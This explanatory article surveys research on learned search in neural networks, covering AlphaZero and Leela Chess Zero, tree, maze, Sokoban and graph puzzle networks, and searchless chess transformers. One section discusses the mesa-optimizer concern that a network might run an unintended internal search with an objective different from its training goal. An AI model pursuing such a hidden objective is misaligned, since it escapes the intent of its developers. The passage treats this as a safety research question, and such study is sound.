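# What chess and Go networks show about learned search, between toy puzzles and language models

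## What are chess and Go networks, and why place them between mazes and language models?

A neural network performs learned search if it internally compares several possible courses of action before it outputs one, and if it learned to do so in training. Researchers have looked for learned search in small networks trained on a single puzzle, such as finding a path through a maze or a tree, and in some cases they could trace the procedure step by step. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, are far harder to examine in this way. Chess and Go networks lie in between. They are much larger than the puzzle networks and play very well, but each plays only one game with fixed rules, and a stronger program can check its moves.

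### From a position to a move

For decades the strongest chess programs paired a fast search with a scoring formula written and tuned by hand. Stockfish, the open-source program that won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship, searched about 70 million positions a second and scored them on features such as material, pawn structure and king safety. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) introduced AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that replaced the formula with a neural network. AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. It searched only 80 thousand chess positions a second and still beat Stockfish.

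AlphaZero's network takes a position and outputs a probability for every move, along with a number between −1 (a loss) and +1 (a win) that estimates how the game will end. The part that computes the probabilities is called the policy network, and the part that computes the estimate is called the value network, though the two share most of their layers. A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. A program can play chess with forward passes alone by making the move with the highest probability. Such a player is called searchless because it never explores continuations several moves deep.

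*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes Leela Chess Zero as an open-source recreation of AlphaZero's approach. The debate over whether chess networks look ahead centres on its network, Leela for short. Older versions were convolutional networks, in which each layer combines information from neighbouring squares. That design suits Go, where the capture of a group of stones depends on the empty points next to it, better than chess, where a queen can cross the whole board in one move. Newer versions are transformers, the architecture of language models, in which information can pass directly between any two squares.

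A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words in a language model and the 64 squares of the board in Leela. Each token has a list of numbers, which the network updates in a series of layers. The version of Leela studied in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) has 768 numbers per token and 15 layers. Within a layer, attention heads move information between tokens. For every pair of squares, a head computes a weight that sets how much information one square takes from the other. A small network then processes each square's list separately. Both steps add their results to the list, and this running total is called the residual stream. Leela has 24 heads in each layer, 360 in all, and each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights. With 109 million parameters, the network is about the size of GPT-2 small,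 a language model from 2019.

After the last layer, the score of a move depends only on the lists at two squares, where the piece starts and where it lands (its target square). Jenner and colleagues found that information about a move tends to sit on the squares involved in that move in earlier layers too. Researchers can therefore test what a single square contributes at a given layer, such as h4 in layer 10. Not every chess transformer has this layout. ALLIE, one of the models that *Chessformer* (2026) compares, reads the sequence of moves that led to a position, much as a language model reads text.

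### The search program outside the network

At full strength, AlphaZero and Leela run their networks many times per move instead of relying on a single forward pass. A conventional program, Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), explores continuations and runs the network on the positions it reaches. MCTS stores a tree whose root is the current position and whose branches are legal moves. For each move *a* from a position *s*, it records the number of visits N(s,a), the policy's probability p(s,a), and Q(s,a), the average value of the positions reached through that move.

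*AlphaViT* (2024) divides the procedure into four steps, which it names select, expand and evaluate, backup, and play. To select, the program walks down the tree from the root and at each position takes the move with the highest

Q(s,a) + k · p(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a)),

where N(s) counts all visits to the position and the constant k sets how much the program explores. The second term favours moves that the policy rates as likely and that the program has hardly tried. As visits to a move accumulate, this term shrinks and the measured average Q takes over. When the walk reaches a position that the tree does not yet contain, the program runs a forward pass on it and stores the outputs. Backup then carries the value up the path, adding one to each visit count and updating each average. After a set number of these simulations the program plays the move it has visited most.

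The same visit counts train the network. For every position in a game of self-play, the search yields a distribution π over moves, proportional to the visit counts at the root or to some power of them, as *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) sets out. The game itself yields a result z. Silver and colleagues adjust the network's parameters θ to reduce the loss

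(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + λ‖θ‖².

The first term pulls the value estimate v towards the result of the game, the second pulls the policy towards the distribution the search produced, and the third keeps the parameters small.

Suppose the policy gives a knight sacrifice a probability of 5%. The program seldom tries it at first, but a simulation that reaches checkmate returns the best possible value, which raises the move's average value, Q, and leads later simulations to choose it more often. If 640 out of 800 simulations pass through the sacrifice, the training target for that move is 0.8. After many such corrections, the network gives sacrifices of this kind a high probability in one forward pass. It then reproduces the outcome of a search, but the loss doesn't determine how. The network may have stored the kinds of position in which the sacrifice works, or it may have learned to work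 through the continuation itself. The same is true of the version of Leela that Jenner and colleagues studied, which learned from the recorded searches of an earlier network.

### Why internal search would matter

The concern behind the question comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019), which calls a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective it represents explicitly. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters in training, is an optimizer in this sense. If it produces a network that also searches in this way, that network is a mesa-optimizer. The definition depends on a system's internal structure, not its behaviour. A bottle cap reliably holds water in a bottle, but only its designer did any searching. Likewise, strong chess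 from a single forward pass does not establish that the network searches.

Hubinger and colleagues worried that a network might run a powerful search its makers never intended, and that its internal objective might differ from the one they trained it on. They illustrate the second worry with an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent may have learned to go to doors or to go to red things, and we can only find out which by testing it in a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors.

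They also expected board games to favour internal search, and sketched a small model of why. Let training have a budget P of optimization to spend, and let the network face N different situations, each of which needs its own policy. Giving the network the ability to search with power x costs f(x) of the budget. The rest, spread over all the situations, leaves (P − f(x))/N for each, while search contributes x in every one of them. The total per situation is

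(P − f(x))/N + x,

and as N grows the first term dwindles and search becomes the better investment. Chess has an enormous number of positions. Hubinger and colleagues thought it plausible that an ordinary network, if one could train it to play chess well, would have to learn something like a tree search.

They called this a toy model, and one of its assumptions fits chess badly. A knight sacrifice that wins in one position wins for the same reason in many others, so a stored heuristic applies to far more positions than the formula assumes. They also expected that pressure to save computing time would work against internal search, and a forward pass through 15 layers leaves little time for it. So the theory gives a reason to look for search in chess networks, but not enough to be confident of finding it.

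Even a clear finding of search would satisfy only part of their definition, which also requires an explicit objective. In a 2024 forum post with the same title as the paper, Erik Jenner thought it quite unlikely that Leela contains a compact representation of its goal that someone could swap for another. This matters to readers worried about misaligned goals, because finding search in a network doesn't show that the network has a goal of its own.

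### One sacrifice, three explanations

In an example puzzle from Jenner and colleagues, White moves a knight to g6, checking the black king on h8. White's queen prevents the king from escaping to g8, so Black has to capture the knight with a pawn. The capture opens the h-file, where the king stands, and White's rook moves to h4 for checkmate. If each player's turn counts as one move, the knight sacrifice is the 1st move, the capture the 2nd and the checkmate the 3rd. This sequence, the best play for both sides, is called the principal variation.

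A network could find the sacrifice by matching a stored multi-move pattern, with the king on h8, the queen covering g8, a knight within reach of g6, and a rook able to swing to the h-file. The pattern allows for the rook's later move because it includes the rook, but the network does not work out what happens after the capture. Training would add exceptions to the pattern, and a commenter on Jenner's post suggested two: a black bishop on d2 that can drop back to h6 and block the mate, and a black knight on g2 that guards h4.

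A network that looks ahead represents the rook's arrival on h4 and chooses the knight move partly on that basis. The bishop on d2 then matters because it spoils the rook's move, and it would matter even if no training game had contained that defence. Look-ahead may follow a single line of play. Jenner's post describes a network that evaluates one promising continuation and, if the result is bad, uses a rule of thumb to choose a safe alternative.

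Learned search requires the network to compare several lines before it chooses, for instance the sacrifice and a quieter rook move, with the consequences of each. Jenner and colleagues claim that Leela looks ahead, but say they did not test for search. However, *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks* reports evidence that the network considers more than one sequence of moves.

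All three mechanisms produce the same knight move. To tell them apart, researchers have to test the network on positions unlike those it trained on, or look at its internal activations, the numbers it computes during a forward pass.

### Reading and disturbing a network

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a chosen fact from a network's activations, such as the square on which the 3rd move will land. An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. The probe might also compute the fact itself instead of reading it from the activations, so Jenner and colleagues trained the same probe on a copy of Leela with random parameters as a baseline.

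Activation patching tests whether a network uses the information in an activation. The experimenter runs the network on a clean position and on a corrupted one, for example with a pawn added, then repeats the clean run with one activation copied from the corrupted run. If the output changes, it depended on information in that activation. Ablation is a blunter method that sets a component to zero, perhaps a single attention weight, and the damage shows what relied on it. In *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, an interview by Daniel Filan, Jenner said that the probe is plainly about future moves but gives only a correlation, while the interventions are causal but need some interpretation before they count as evidence of look-ahead.

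Researchers often state the size of these effects in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a move of probability p. A move at 50% has odds of 1 and log-odds of 0. In one of the patching experiments on Leela, the average drop was 1.88. A drop of that size cuts the odds of a 50% move from 1 to e^(−1.88) ≈ 0.153, so its probability falls to 0.153/1.153, or about 13%. The same drop takes a move from 90% to about 58%, because its log-odds fall from 2.20 to 0.32.

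### The step from mazes to language models

Jenner and colleagues chose chess as "a good compromise between realism and practicality". Chess is practical because people know how to write a chess engine by hand, so they know what kind of reasoning to look for, and for a well-chosen puzzle they know the correct line in advance. Leela is realistic because its developers wanted a strong player and did not design its training to make search appear. Jenner told Filan that humans and hand-written programs of similar strength have to search a great deal, so it was natural to ask whether the network does something similar.

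Small transformers have learned to search in mazes and trees, but they had one puzzle and little else to learn, so the result may depend heavily on that setting. Leela, a chess network, has a hundred million parameters and ample room to store patterns. If it still searches within a forward pass, that would be some evidence that gradient descent finds search wherever a task rewards it. Search in language models would then seem more likely too, because their training includes many tasks that reward planning. If Leela relies on stored patterns alone, the maze results look more like products of a narrow puzzle. Jenner and colleagues allow that chess may favour look-ahead to an unusual degree, so the presence of search in Leela would be only weak evidence about a network trained on text. Its absence would be more informative, because Leela's training targets came from a search.

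## What did small networks trained on mazes, trees and Sokoban show about learned search?

The best evidence that a neural network can learn to search comes from small networks trained on puzzles, and the most detailed evidence comes from one that finds paths through trees.

### Climbing a tree

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a small network to find paths through trees of 16 nodes joined by arrows, called edges. Every node except the root had one parent, and no node had more than two children. Each training example listed the edges of a random tree in shuffled order, then named a goal, which was always a leaf (a node without children), and the root. The network had to output the nodes from the root to the goal. It had 6 layers with one attention head each, and 1.2 million parameters.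 After training on 150,000 trees, it gave the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new ones. The researchers' formula gives about 2 × 10²⁰ possible trees, far too many to memorise.

The network Brinkmann and colleagues studied works from the goal up to the root, a procedure they call backward chaining. Each node has only one parent, so the network never has to choose between branches, as it would at a node with two children if it started from the root.

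In a smaller tree, the root A has children B and C, B has D and E, C has F and G, and F has H and I. The goal is I, so the network should output C, then F, then I. It finds C as follows.

1. In layer 1, the attention head copies the first node of every edge to the position of the second. The position of I in the edge F→I now holds both ends of that edge. The head also copies the goal, I, to the last position in the input, where the network produces its answer.
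2. In layer 2, the head at the last position finds the edge that ends in I and copies its first node, F.
3. In layer 3, it finds the edge that ends in F and copies C.
4. In layer 4, it finds the edge that ends in C and copies A. The chain has reached the node where the path begins, and the network outputs C, the node just below it.

The network then runs again to find the next node, this time starting from C.

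Since the first layer only prepares the edges, a network with L layers can climb at most L − 1 edges, which is five here. Brinkmann and colleagues tested this account with a strict form of activation patching. They replaced the output of each layer's head with its output on a different tree that had the same node at the corresponding height above the goal. If the head's output depends only on that node, the swap should not hurt performance. For paths of up to five edges, the network kept close to 100% of its performance.

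For longer paths, the network also uses input positions that hold nothing useful, such as the commas between edges, as scratch space. While the last position climbs from the goal, these positions climb from other nodes. If the climb from the goal has reached a node X, and a scratch position already holds the path that leads down to X, the network can copy that path over and move up several edges at once. Replacing the contents of the scratch positions had no effect on paths of up to four edges and very little on paths of five, but a significant effect on longer ones.

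The last two layers also apply a rule of thumb, raising the scores of the current node's non-leaf children. At C in the example, the rule raises F's score but not G's, because F has children, and it would do so even if G were the goal. The rule is often right on long paths. So the network has a real procedure for short paths but relies partly on guesswork for long ones. Brinkmann and colleagues examined only inputs that listed the edges from the leaves upward, and had only preliminary signs of a similar mechanism for other orders.

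Backward chaining is a form of look-ahead, since the network computes its next step from steps further along the path. But it is not clearly learned search, because a climb towards the root never involves a choice, and the network combines its parallel climbs without comparing them.

The depth limit applies to one forward pass. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) shows mathematically that even a one-layer transformer can learn the same task if it can write out its steps. The transformer first writes the path from the goal up to the root, then reverses it.

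### Mazes: a map, but no route-finder

Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023), in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, gave transformers mazes as text, with a shuffled list of the connections between neighbouring cells followed by the start, the target and the shortest path. Their best network had about 9.6 million parameters. It found the exact shortest path in 82.4% of new 6 × 6 mazes without loops, but in only 29.3% of 7 × 7 mazes, which were larger than the dense mazes in its training. Its output still ended on the target in 98.4% of the larger mazes, but only 29.7% of the paths respected the walls, so the network had evidently learned to end a path at the target more reliably than to find a valid route there.

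Linear probes could reconstruct almost the entire maze from the activations at a single token after the second layer. The probes improved most sharply at the same stages of training as the network's performance. Ivanitskiy and colleagues called this correlation suggestive but incomplete evidence that the network uses its internal representation of the maze.

In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) intervened on the activations of two networks, each with 6 layers and about 19 million parameters, that solved 96.6% and 94.3% of mazes. They trained another network, a sparse autoencoder, to break the activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features stood for individual connections in the maze. When the researchers switched on the feature for a connection that the input didn't contain, the network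 could route its path through that opening. Adding connections worked more reliably than removing them. One of the two networks failed on inputs with more connections than its training inputs had, but it responded correctly in 35% of cases when the researchers added a connection directly to its activations.

These networks build a map of the maze and use it. A search procedure would need such a map, but neither study traced how the network uses the map to find the route. The maze results therefore provide less evidence about learned search than the tree results do.

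### Plans inside Sokoban agents

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto target squares and can't pull them back, so one careless push may make a level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez and colleagues (2019) trained networks to play it by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour. The networks were recurrent, meaning that they applied the same layers repeatedly and carried activations from one step to the next. They had no built-in model of the game or search program, but they still behaved as though they planned. For example, they solved more levels when they had extra time to compute.

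In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside an agent of this kind. They trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which a box would next leave it. Across the whole board, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes became more accurate when the agent had to stand still for five steps before acting.

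Bush and colleagues then built levels with a long route and a short one, which the agent normally takes. They added the probes' directions to the agent's activations to mark the short route as unused and point the agent towards the long one. As a baseline, they did the same with the directions of random probes. The table gives the share of attempts in which the agent solved the level by the long route.

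| Layer | Agent's walk, trained probe | Agent's walk, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The baseline is rough because results from the five random probes varied widely, with standard deviations above 30 points for the agent's walk. The gap is still large, especially in the third layer.

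Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a harder test on a similar agent with 1.29 million parameters, intervening at ordinary points in difficult levels rather than in purpose-built ones. Their probe for box movements predicted at least 90% of pushes 50 steps in advance. Editing the activations changed a box's direction as intended in 49.3% of cases, and in 82.5% when they counted success in any alternative direction that didn't immediately ruin the level. Editing the agent's predicted walk worked in only 7.1% of cases, probably because the walk matters only when the agent isn't pushing a box. Bush and colleagues had set up that situation in the levels where they redirected its walk.

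The agent also tended to walk in circles without touching a box, although every step reduced its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues found that its plan was worse than usual when a circle began and improved faster during the circle than at other times. When they made the agent stand still for six steps at the start, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. The agent had apparently learned to delay until its plan was better.

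The two teams disagreed about whether the agent searches. Bush and colleagues described the process as a parallel search from both ends, in which the agent extends routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets and drops those that fail. They based this on examples of plans changing over time. Taufeeque and colleagues required the agent to choose the plan with the best predicted outcome, a standard close to that of learned search. They found no sign that the agent stored a value for each plan, and the levels on which extra time helped were not those where a conventional search program had to examine more positions. They concluded, with low confidence, that the agent doesn't search in this sense.

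*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by some of the same researchers, showed that the network stores its plan in channels, which are grids with one number for each square of the board. A high number in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 held parts of routes. Erasing what those 59 carried over from earlier steps cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 cut it by 10.5%.

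The weights between the channels extend a route by one square at a time, forward from boxes and backward from targets. Obstacles produce negative activations in the channels, which spread back along a blocked route and cancel its last steps, letting an alternative emerge. Where two routes conflict, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other. Multiplying the extension weights by 1.4 enabled an agent trained only on 10 × 10 boards to solve a 40 × 40 level. The researchers found similar weights in four other networks they trained from different random starting points.

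So alternative routes compete inside the agent. Whether this counts as search in the full sense depends on whether the stronger activation reflects a prediction that its route will turn out better, which remains an open question. I would place the agent between look-ahead and learned search, and closer to search than the tree network.

### Graphs, and the limits of training

A tree has one route to each node, but in a general graph several edges can lead to the same node, and wrong branches can run long. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on graphs whose edges never form a loop. Given a start and a goal, the network had to name the next node on a path between them. They measured a graph's difficulty by how many steps the network must explore to be sure of the answer. This is the length of the correct path or of the longest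 wrong branch, whichever is shorter, because the network can either reach the goal or rule out the alternatives.

Saparov and colleagues trained a 6-layer network on 883 million randomly generated graphs of up to 41 nodes. It did badly even on graphs that required looking five steps ahead. Most random graphs require only one or two steps, so it had trained on few harder examples. The researchers then generated graphs in which each number of steps was equally common and simple shortcuts didn't work. A network of the same design trained on these graphs was nearly perfect on every test set. When the training graphs required at most 12 steps, the network did well on graphs that required 13 or 14 but not on those that required more.

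To find out how the successful networks solved the task, Saparov and colleagues altered individual attention weights to see which ones mattered, then reconstructed how information flowed through the network for each input. Each node's position appears to store the set of nodes reachable from it, and each layer merges the sets of connected nodes. If one set covers four steps and another covers the next four, the merged set covers eight. In theory the reach doubles with every layer, so k layers of merging cover 2ᵏ steps, whereas backward chaining adds only one edge per layer. The researchers found this pattern in the trained networks but not in an untrained one. They hypothesise that the network merges sets for all nodes at once. If so, it explores wrong branches along with the right one, which is closer to learned search than climbing a tree is.

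The method can in principle handle large graphs, but training often failed to find it. With 8 layers and a fixed width, the fraction of networks that learned the task shrank towards zero as the graphs grew, across 14 random starting points for each graph size. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, larger networks needed no less training than smaller ones to solve the task. Letting the network write out its search step by step made the task easier to learn, but it still struggled as the graphs grew. These networks were all small, and Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that much larger ones, or a training schedule that moves from easy graphs to hard ones, might do better.

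*Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) also finds that enlarging the network helps only a little. Its transformers learned which nodes connect in low-dimensional grids, but struggled with higher-dimensional grids and with graphs made of many separate chains. Training on larger graphs helped more than enlarging the network. This seems to conflict with the finding that larger graphs are harder to learn, though the tasks and graph families differ.

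### Claims to carry over

The toy studies support four claims, and any of them could hold in a larger network while the others fail.

1. Gradient descent can produce a network that works several steps ahead internally. The tree network establishes this for a single forward pass, because researchers traced the procedure and predicted which changes would leave it intact. That a network also compares alternatives has weaker support, from the competing routes in Sokoban and the reachable sets in graphs.

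2. The procedures look little like MCTS, which explores one continuation after another. Toy networks extend many partial paths in parallel, store them at positions tied to particular nodes or squares, and join them up. Several of them work backward from the goal.

3. The procedures break down with depth and size. The tree network can climb only five edges directly and then leans on merging and a rule of thumb. The graph networks rarely learned the task at all once the graphs were large enough, and adding parameters didn't cure this at the scales that researchers tried.

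4. Training favours search when shortcuts fail. The argument from *Risks from Learned Optimization* was that search pays off when a network faces a great many different situations. Random graphs supplied hundreds of millions of them, and the network still failed to learn a general search, since most could be solved by looking a step or two ahead. It learned one when the training data made deep problems common. The puzzles had another feature that probably helped: each input marks the goal, so a network can start there and work back, whereas a chess position does not show where the checkmate will be.

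## How well can a transformer play chess without search?

AlphaZero and Leela owe much of their strength to search, so the network's own ability is only visible when it plays without search. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang et al., 2024) tested this ability by training transformers to reproduce the judgements of Stockfish, which searches, and then having them play without searching. This approach is called amortized planning because Stockfish does the heavy computation once, when it prepares the training data, and the network learns to give similar answers with much less computation.

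### Fifteen billion scored moves

ChessBench is a public dataset of 15.3 billion scored chess moves. Its positions come from 10 million games that people played on Lichess, a free chess site. Removing repeated positions left about 530 million, and Stockfish 16 spent 50 milliseconds scoring each legal move in each position. A single copy of Stockfish would have needed 8,864 days to score all the moves.

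Stockfish gives its scores in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Ruoss and colleagues converted a score c into a chance of winning with Lichess's standard formula,

win % = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368 c)).

A one-pawn advantage (c = 100) becomes 59%, and a three-pawn advantage becomes 75%. A forced checkmate counts as 100% however long it takes. The researchers divided the range from 0 to 100% into 128 equal bins and trained the network to predict the right bin, much as a language model predicts the next word from a fixed list.

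"Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search" describes transformers with 9 million, 136 million and 270 million parameters, the largest with 16 layers. Each network reads a 77-character text description of the position, which leaves out the earlier moves of the game.

### Three ways to choose a move

Ruoss and colleagues compared three training targets, each of which produces a different kind of player. In the formulas, s is a position, a is a legal move, and z is the win percentage a bin represents.

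- The action-value network reads a position together with one legal move and predicts the win percentage after that move. The player chooses the move with the highest expected value:

  argmaxₐ Σ z · P(z | s, a).

- The state-value network reads only a position. An ordinary program applies the rules of chess to produce the position T(s, a) that follows each legal move, and the player chooses the move that leaves the opponent worst off:

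  argminₐ Σ z · P(z | T(s, a)).

- The best-move network reads a position and outputs a probability for every move, having learned only which move Stockfish ranked first. The player chooses the most probable one:

  argmaxₐ P(a | s).

A chess position has roughly 30 legal moves on average, so the action-value and state-value players each run their networks about 30 times per turn, and an outside program compares the results. For the state-value player, that program first applies the rules to look one move ahead. Only the best-move player chooses its move from a single forward pass.

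All three players count as searchless, but their networks perform different tasks. The action-value network receives only one move at a time and can't compare it with others, so learning to search would help it less, though it might still look ahead from that move. The main results of Ruoss and colleagues all come from action-value players.

To compare the targets, the researchers trained 9-million-parameter networks on one million games. They tested the networks on Lichess puzzles, where a player must find every move of the solution, and in games against each other. Elo is a rating of playing strength calculated from game results, and a 400-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 91%. The table gives each player's Elo lead over the best-move player.

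| Player | Puzzles solved | Elo lead, same games | Elo lead, same number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action value | 83.3% | +492 | +252 |
| State value | 77.5% | +257 | +264 |
| Best move | 65.7% | 0 | 0 |

The action-value network learned from about 30 times as many examples as the other two, because each position gives a score for every legal move but only one state value and one best move. Ruoss and colleagues suspected that the extra data explained much of its advantage, so they retrained all three networks on 40 million examples each. The gap between the action-value and state-value players disappeared (last column).

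The best-move player stayed about 250 points behind. Ruoss and colleagues think its training data contained less information, because a best-move label doesn't record how good the other moves were. They expect training on Stockfish's full ranking of the moves to close most of the gap, but they did not try it. Another possible reason is that the best-move player has only one pass to choose a move, compared with about 30 for the others.

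The best-move network learned the rules. Nothing prevented it from outputting an illegal move, but its move was legal in at least 99.5% of positions. Looking ahead would require at least this much knowledge of how the pieces move.

### Ratings and the players behind them

When trained on the full dataset, larger networks played better. In a tournament among programs, the networks with 9 million, 136 million and 270 million parameters reached Elo ratings of 2025, 2259 and 2299, respectively. They solved 88.9%, 94.5% and 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a general language model, solved 66.5%.

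Ruoss and colleagues entered AlphaZero and T82, a network from the Leela project, in the same tournament. Each played with its policy network alone, with its value network evaluating each legal move once, and with 400 MCTS simulations. Brackets show the share of puzzles solved.

| Network | One pass | One pass per legal move | 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 (56.1%) | 1992 (82.0%) | 2470 (95.6%) |
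| Leela T82 | 2292 (88.6%) | 2418 (95.9%) | 2858 (99.6%) |
| DeepMind's 270-million network | – | 2299 (95.4%) | – |

The 270-million-parameter network almost matched AlphaZero with search on puzzles, but not in games. Stockfish with 50 milliseconds per legal move, the setting that produced the training data, rated 2711. By the usual Elo formula, the network would score about 9% of the points against Stockfish at that setting and about 4% against Leela with search.

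The 270-million-parameter network's best-known rating is 2895, which it reached against humans on Lichess in blitz, a fast form of chess. Ruoss and colleagues call this grandmaster level. Against other programs on the same site, it was rated 2299. Its tournament rating is also 2299, but only because the researchers used the Lichess figure to set their tournament scale. The 2895 rating doesn't mean that the network was stronger than Stockfish, which was rated 2711, because the two ratings come from different sets of opponents.

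Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons why the network's rating is nearly 600 points lower against programs than against humans. Human players often resign lost positions, while programs play on and sometimes escape. Few people on Lichess play against programs, so the two groups' ratings may not be comparable. Programs also punish tactical mistakes that humans miss. The chess masters who reviewed the network's games found that in most of its losses to programs, a single tactical blunder decided the game.

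In one of those games, the network's bishop captured a pawn on h3. White pushed a pawn to g4, which cut off the bishop's retreat, and then took the bishop with the queen. Counting both players' moves from the bishop's capture, the queen's capture was the fourth. A player who reliably looked four moves ahead would not have taken the pawn. The network evidently did not look that far ahead here, although it may in other positions.

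Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid the word "grandmaster" for any of these networks. They point out that the evidence from games against humans is all online blitz, apart from one reported five-game exhibition against a player rated 2100. They also note that online ratings run well above over-the-board ratings. Nobody has tested the networks at the slow time controls of serious competition, which give human players time to calculate.

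The DeepMind player also used Stockfish to help finish won games. Every forced mate counts as 100%, so the network gives a mate in three the same value as a mate in five. It chooses each move without a record of earlier ones, so it can switch between winning plans and fail to win. When the network rated all of its top five moves above 99%, Stockfish chose among them. A separate rule guarded against draws by repetition, which the network can't detect without the history of the game. Stockfish was used only in positions that were already won, so it does not explain how the network reached them.

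### Leela's networks from a single pass

T82's policy network reached a rating of 2292 with one forward pass per move, level with the DeepMind player, which ran its network about 30 times per move. It was clearly weaker on puzzles, solving 88.6% against the DeepMind player's 95.4%.

T82 is almost certainly a transformer, although Ruoss and colleagues describe it as a convolutional network with 768 filters and 15 blocks. The "24h" in its full name, T82-768x15x24h, refers to 24 attention heads, which an ordinary convolutional network doesn't have. Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024) gives the same shape, 15 layers of width 768 with 24 heads, for BT3, one of the project's transformers. The project's download page, Leela Chess Zero's *Best Networks*, lists that network as BT3-768x15x24h.

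The error may come from the same page, which lists all of its networks under the headings "Filters" and "Blocks". Those terms describe convolutional networks, but the page also uses them for BT4, a transformer. Ruoss and colleagues also say that the project had not published T82's architecture when they wrote. The correction matters because the version of Leela that Jenner and colleagues examined for look-ahead has the same shape as T82, so the rating of 2292 is a reasonable guide to how well a network of that kind plays from one forward pass.

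The Leela developers compared their transformers with T78, their strongest convolutional network, in which information needs at least seven steps to travel between opposite corners of the board. Their first transformer, BT1, was only 13 Elo stronger than T78 when both played from a single pass. BT2 added a component that adjusts the links between squares to the position, for example by weakening links between distant squares when pawns block the board, and was 123 Elo stronger than T78. BT3 was 179 Elo stronger and BT4 was 270 Elo stronger, although BT4 has slightly fewer parameters than T78 and needs less computation.

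Two papers rate their networks on the scale that Ruoss and colleagues set, with DeepMind's 270-million-parameter network fixed at 2299. The largest network in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, with 243 million parameters, reached 2347 playing from its policy output and 2385 playing from its value output. Leela-CF, the 191-million-parameter network in *Chessformer*, reached 2374 from policy and 2466 from value, while a convolutional Leela network of nearly the same size reached 2096 and 2168. One pass of Leela-CF takes 7.6 billion arithmetic operations, and a turn by the DeepMind player takes about 427 billion.

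These networks learned from games in which an earlier Leela transformer searched 600 positions per move, so their policy networks learned from the whole distribution of moves that the search explored. Ruoss and colleagues thought this kind of training would help their best-move player. The strong one-pass results fit that expectation but don't confirm it, because the architecture, the teacher and the amount of data also differed.

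Small differences between results from different papers mean little, because the same network can score differently in each. The 270-million-parameter network solved 95.4% of the puzzles in the paper that introduced it, 94.2% in *Chessformer* and 93.5% in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*. AlphaZero's policy network has a rating of 1777 in the first of these papers and 1620 in the last.

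Value networks play better than policy networks throughout these comparisons, but they need one run per legal move. Leela Chess Zero's *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024) reports an advantage of about 150 Elo on puzzles. The value network evaluates the position after each move, so the outside program has already looked one move ahead. The size of the advantage suggests that one pass of the policy network doesn't fully make up for that step.

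In the newest attempt to strengthen one-pass play, Miłosz and colleagues started from the released Leela-CF network. They argued that copying a search prepares a network poorly for playing without one, and they trained Leela-CF further by having it play against itself with a single pass per move. The best version gained 16.6 ± 8.3 Elo, which would put it at about 2390. In 1,000 games against the original, it won 361, drew 318 and lost 321. Miłosz and colleagues warn that they chose this version as the best of many, so part of the gain is probably luck. By their figures, 2,000 further training steps could add little to the strength the network had gained by copying search.

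### More layers, more thinking time

A transformer that searched internally would have to carry out the search steps one after another in its layers. The tree-climbing network in the previous section, for instance, could climb only one edge per layer. Ruoss and colleagues varied the number of layers with this possibility in mind. They kept the total number of parameters the same, so deeper networks were also narrower.

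| Layers | Puzzles solved | Agreement with Stockfish's best move |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54.7% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 40.5% | 44.3% |
| 8 | 79.5% | 60.7% |
| 16 | 81.3% | 61.6% |
| 32 | 79.5% | 61.2% |

The paper concludes that depth matters up to about 16 layers but not beyond that. The biggest improvement came between 4 and 8 layers. The 4-layer network did worse than the 2-layer one, which a steady benefit from depth doesn't explain. Either training went badly in that run or the trade-off between depth and width is less regular than it seems.

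It is hard to draw conclusions about search from the levelling-off. With 32 layers, the network may have had enough steps but too little width to represent the position well. Depth can also help a network recognise complicated patterns without search, because later layers build on what earlier layers detect. A more direct test would hold the width fixed, add layers, and check whether the gains come mostly from puzzles with long solutions, but the ablation gives only the overall score.

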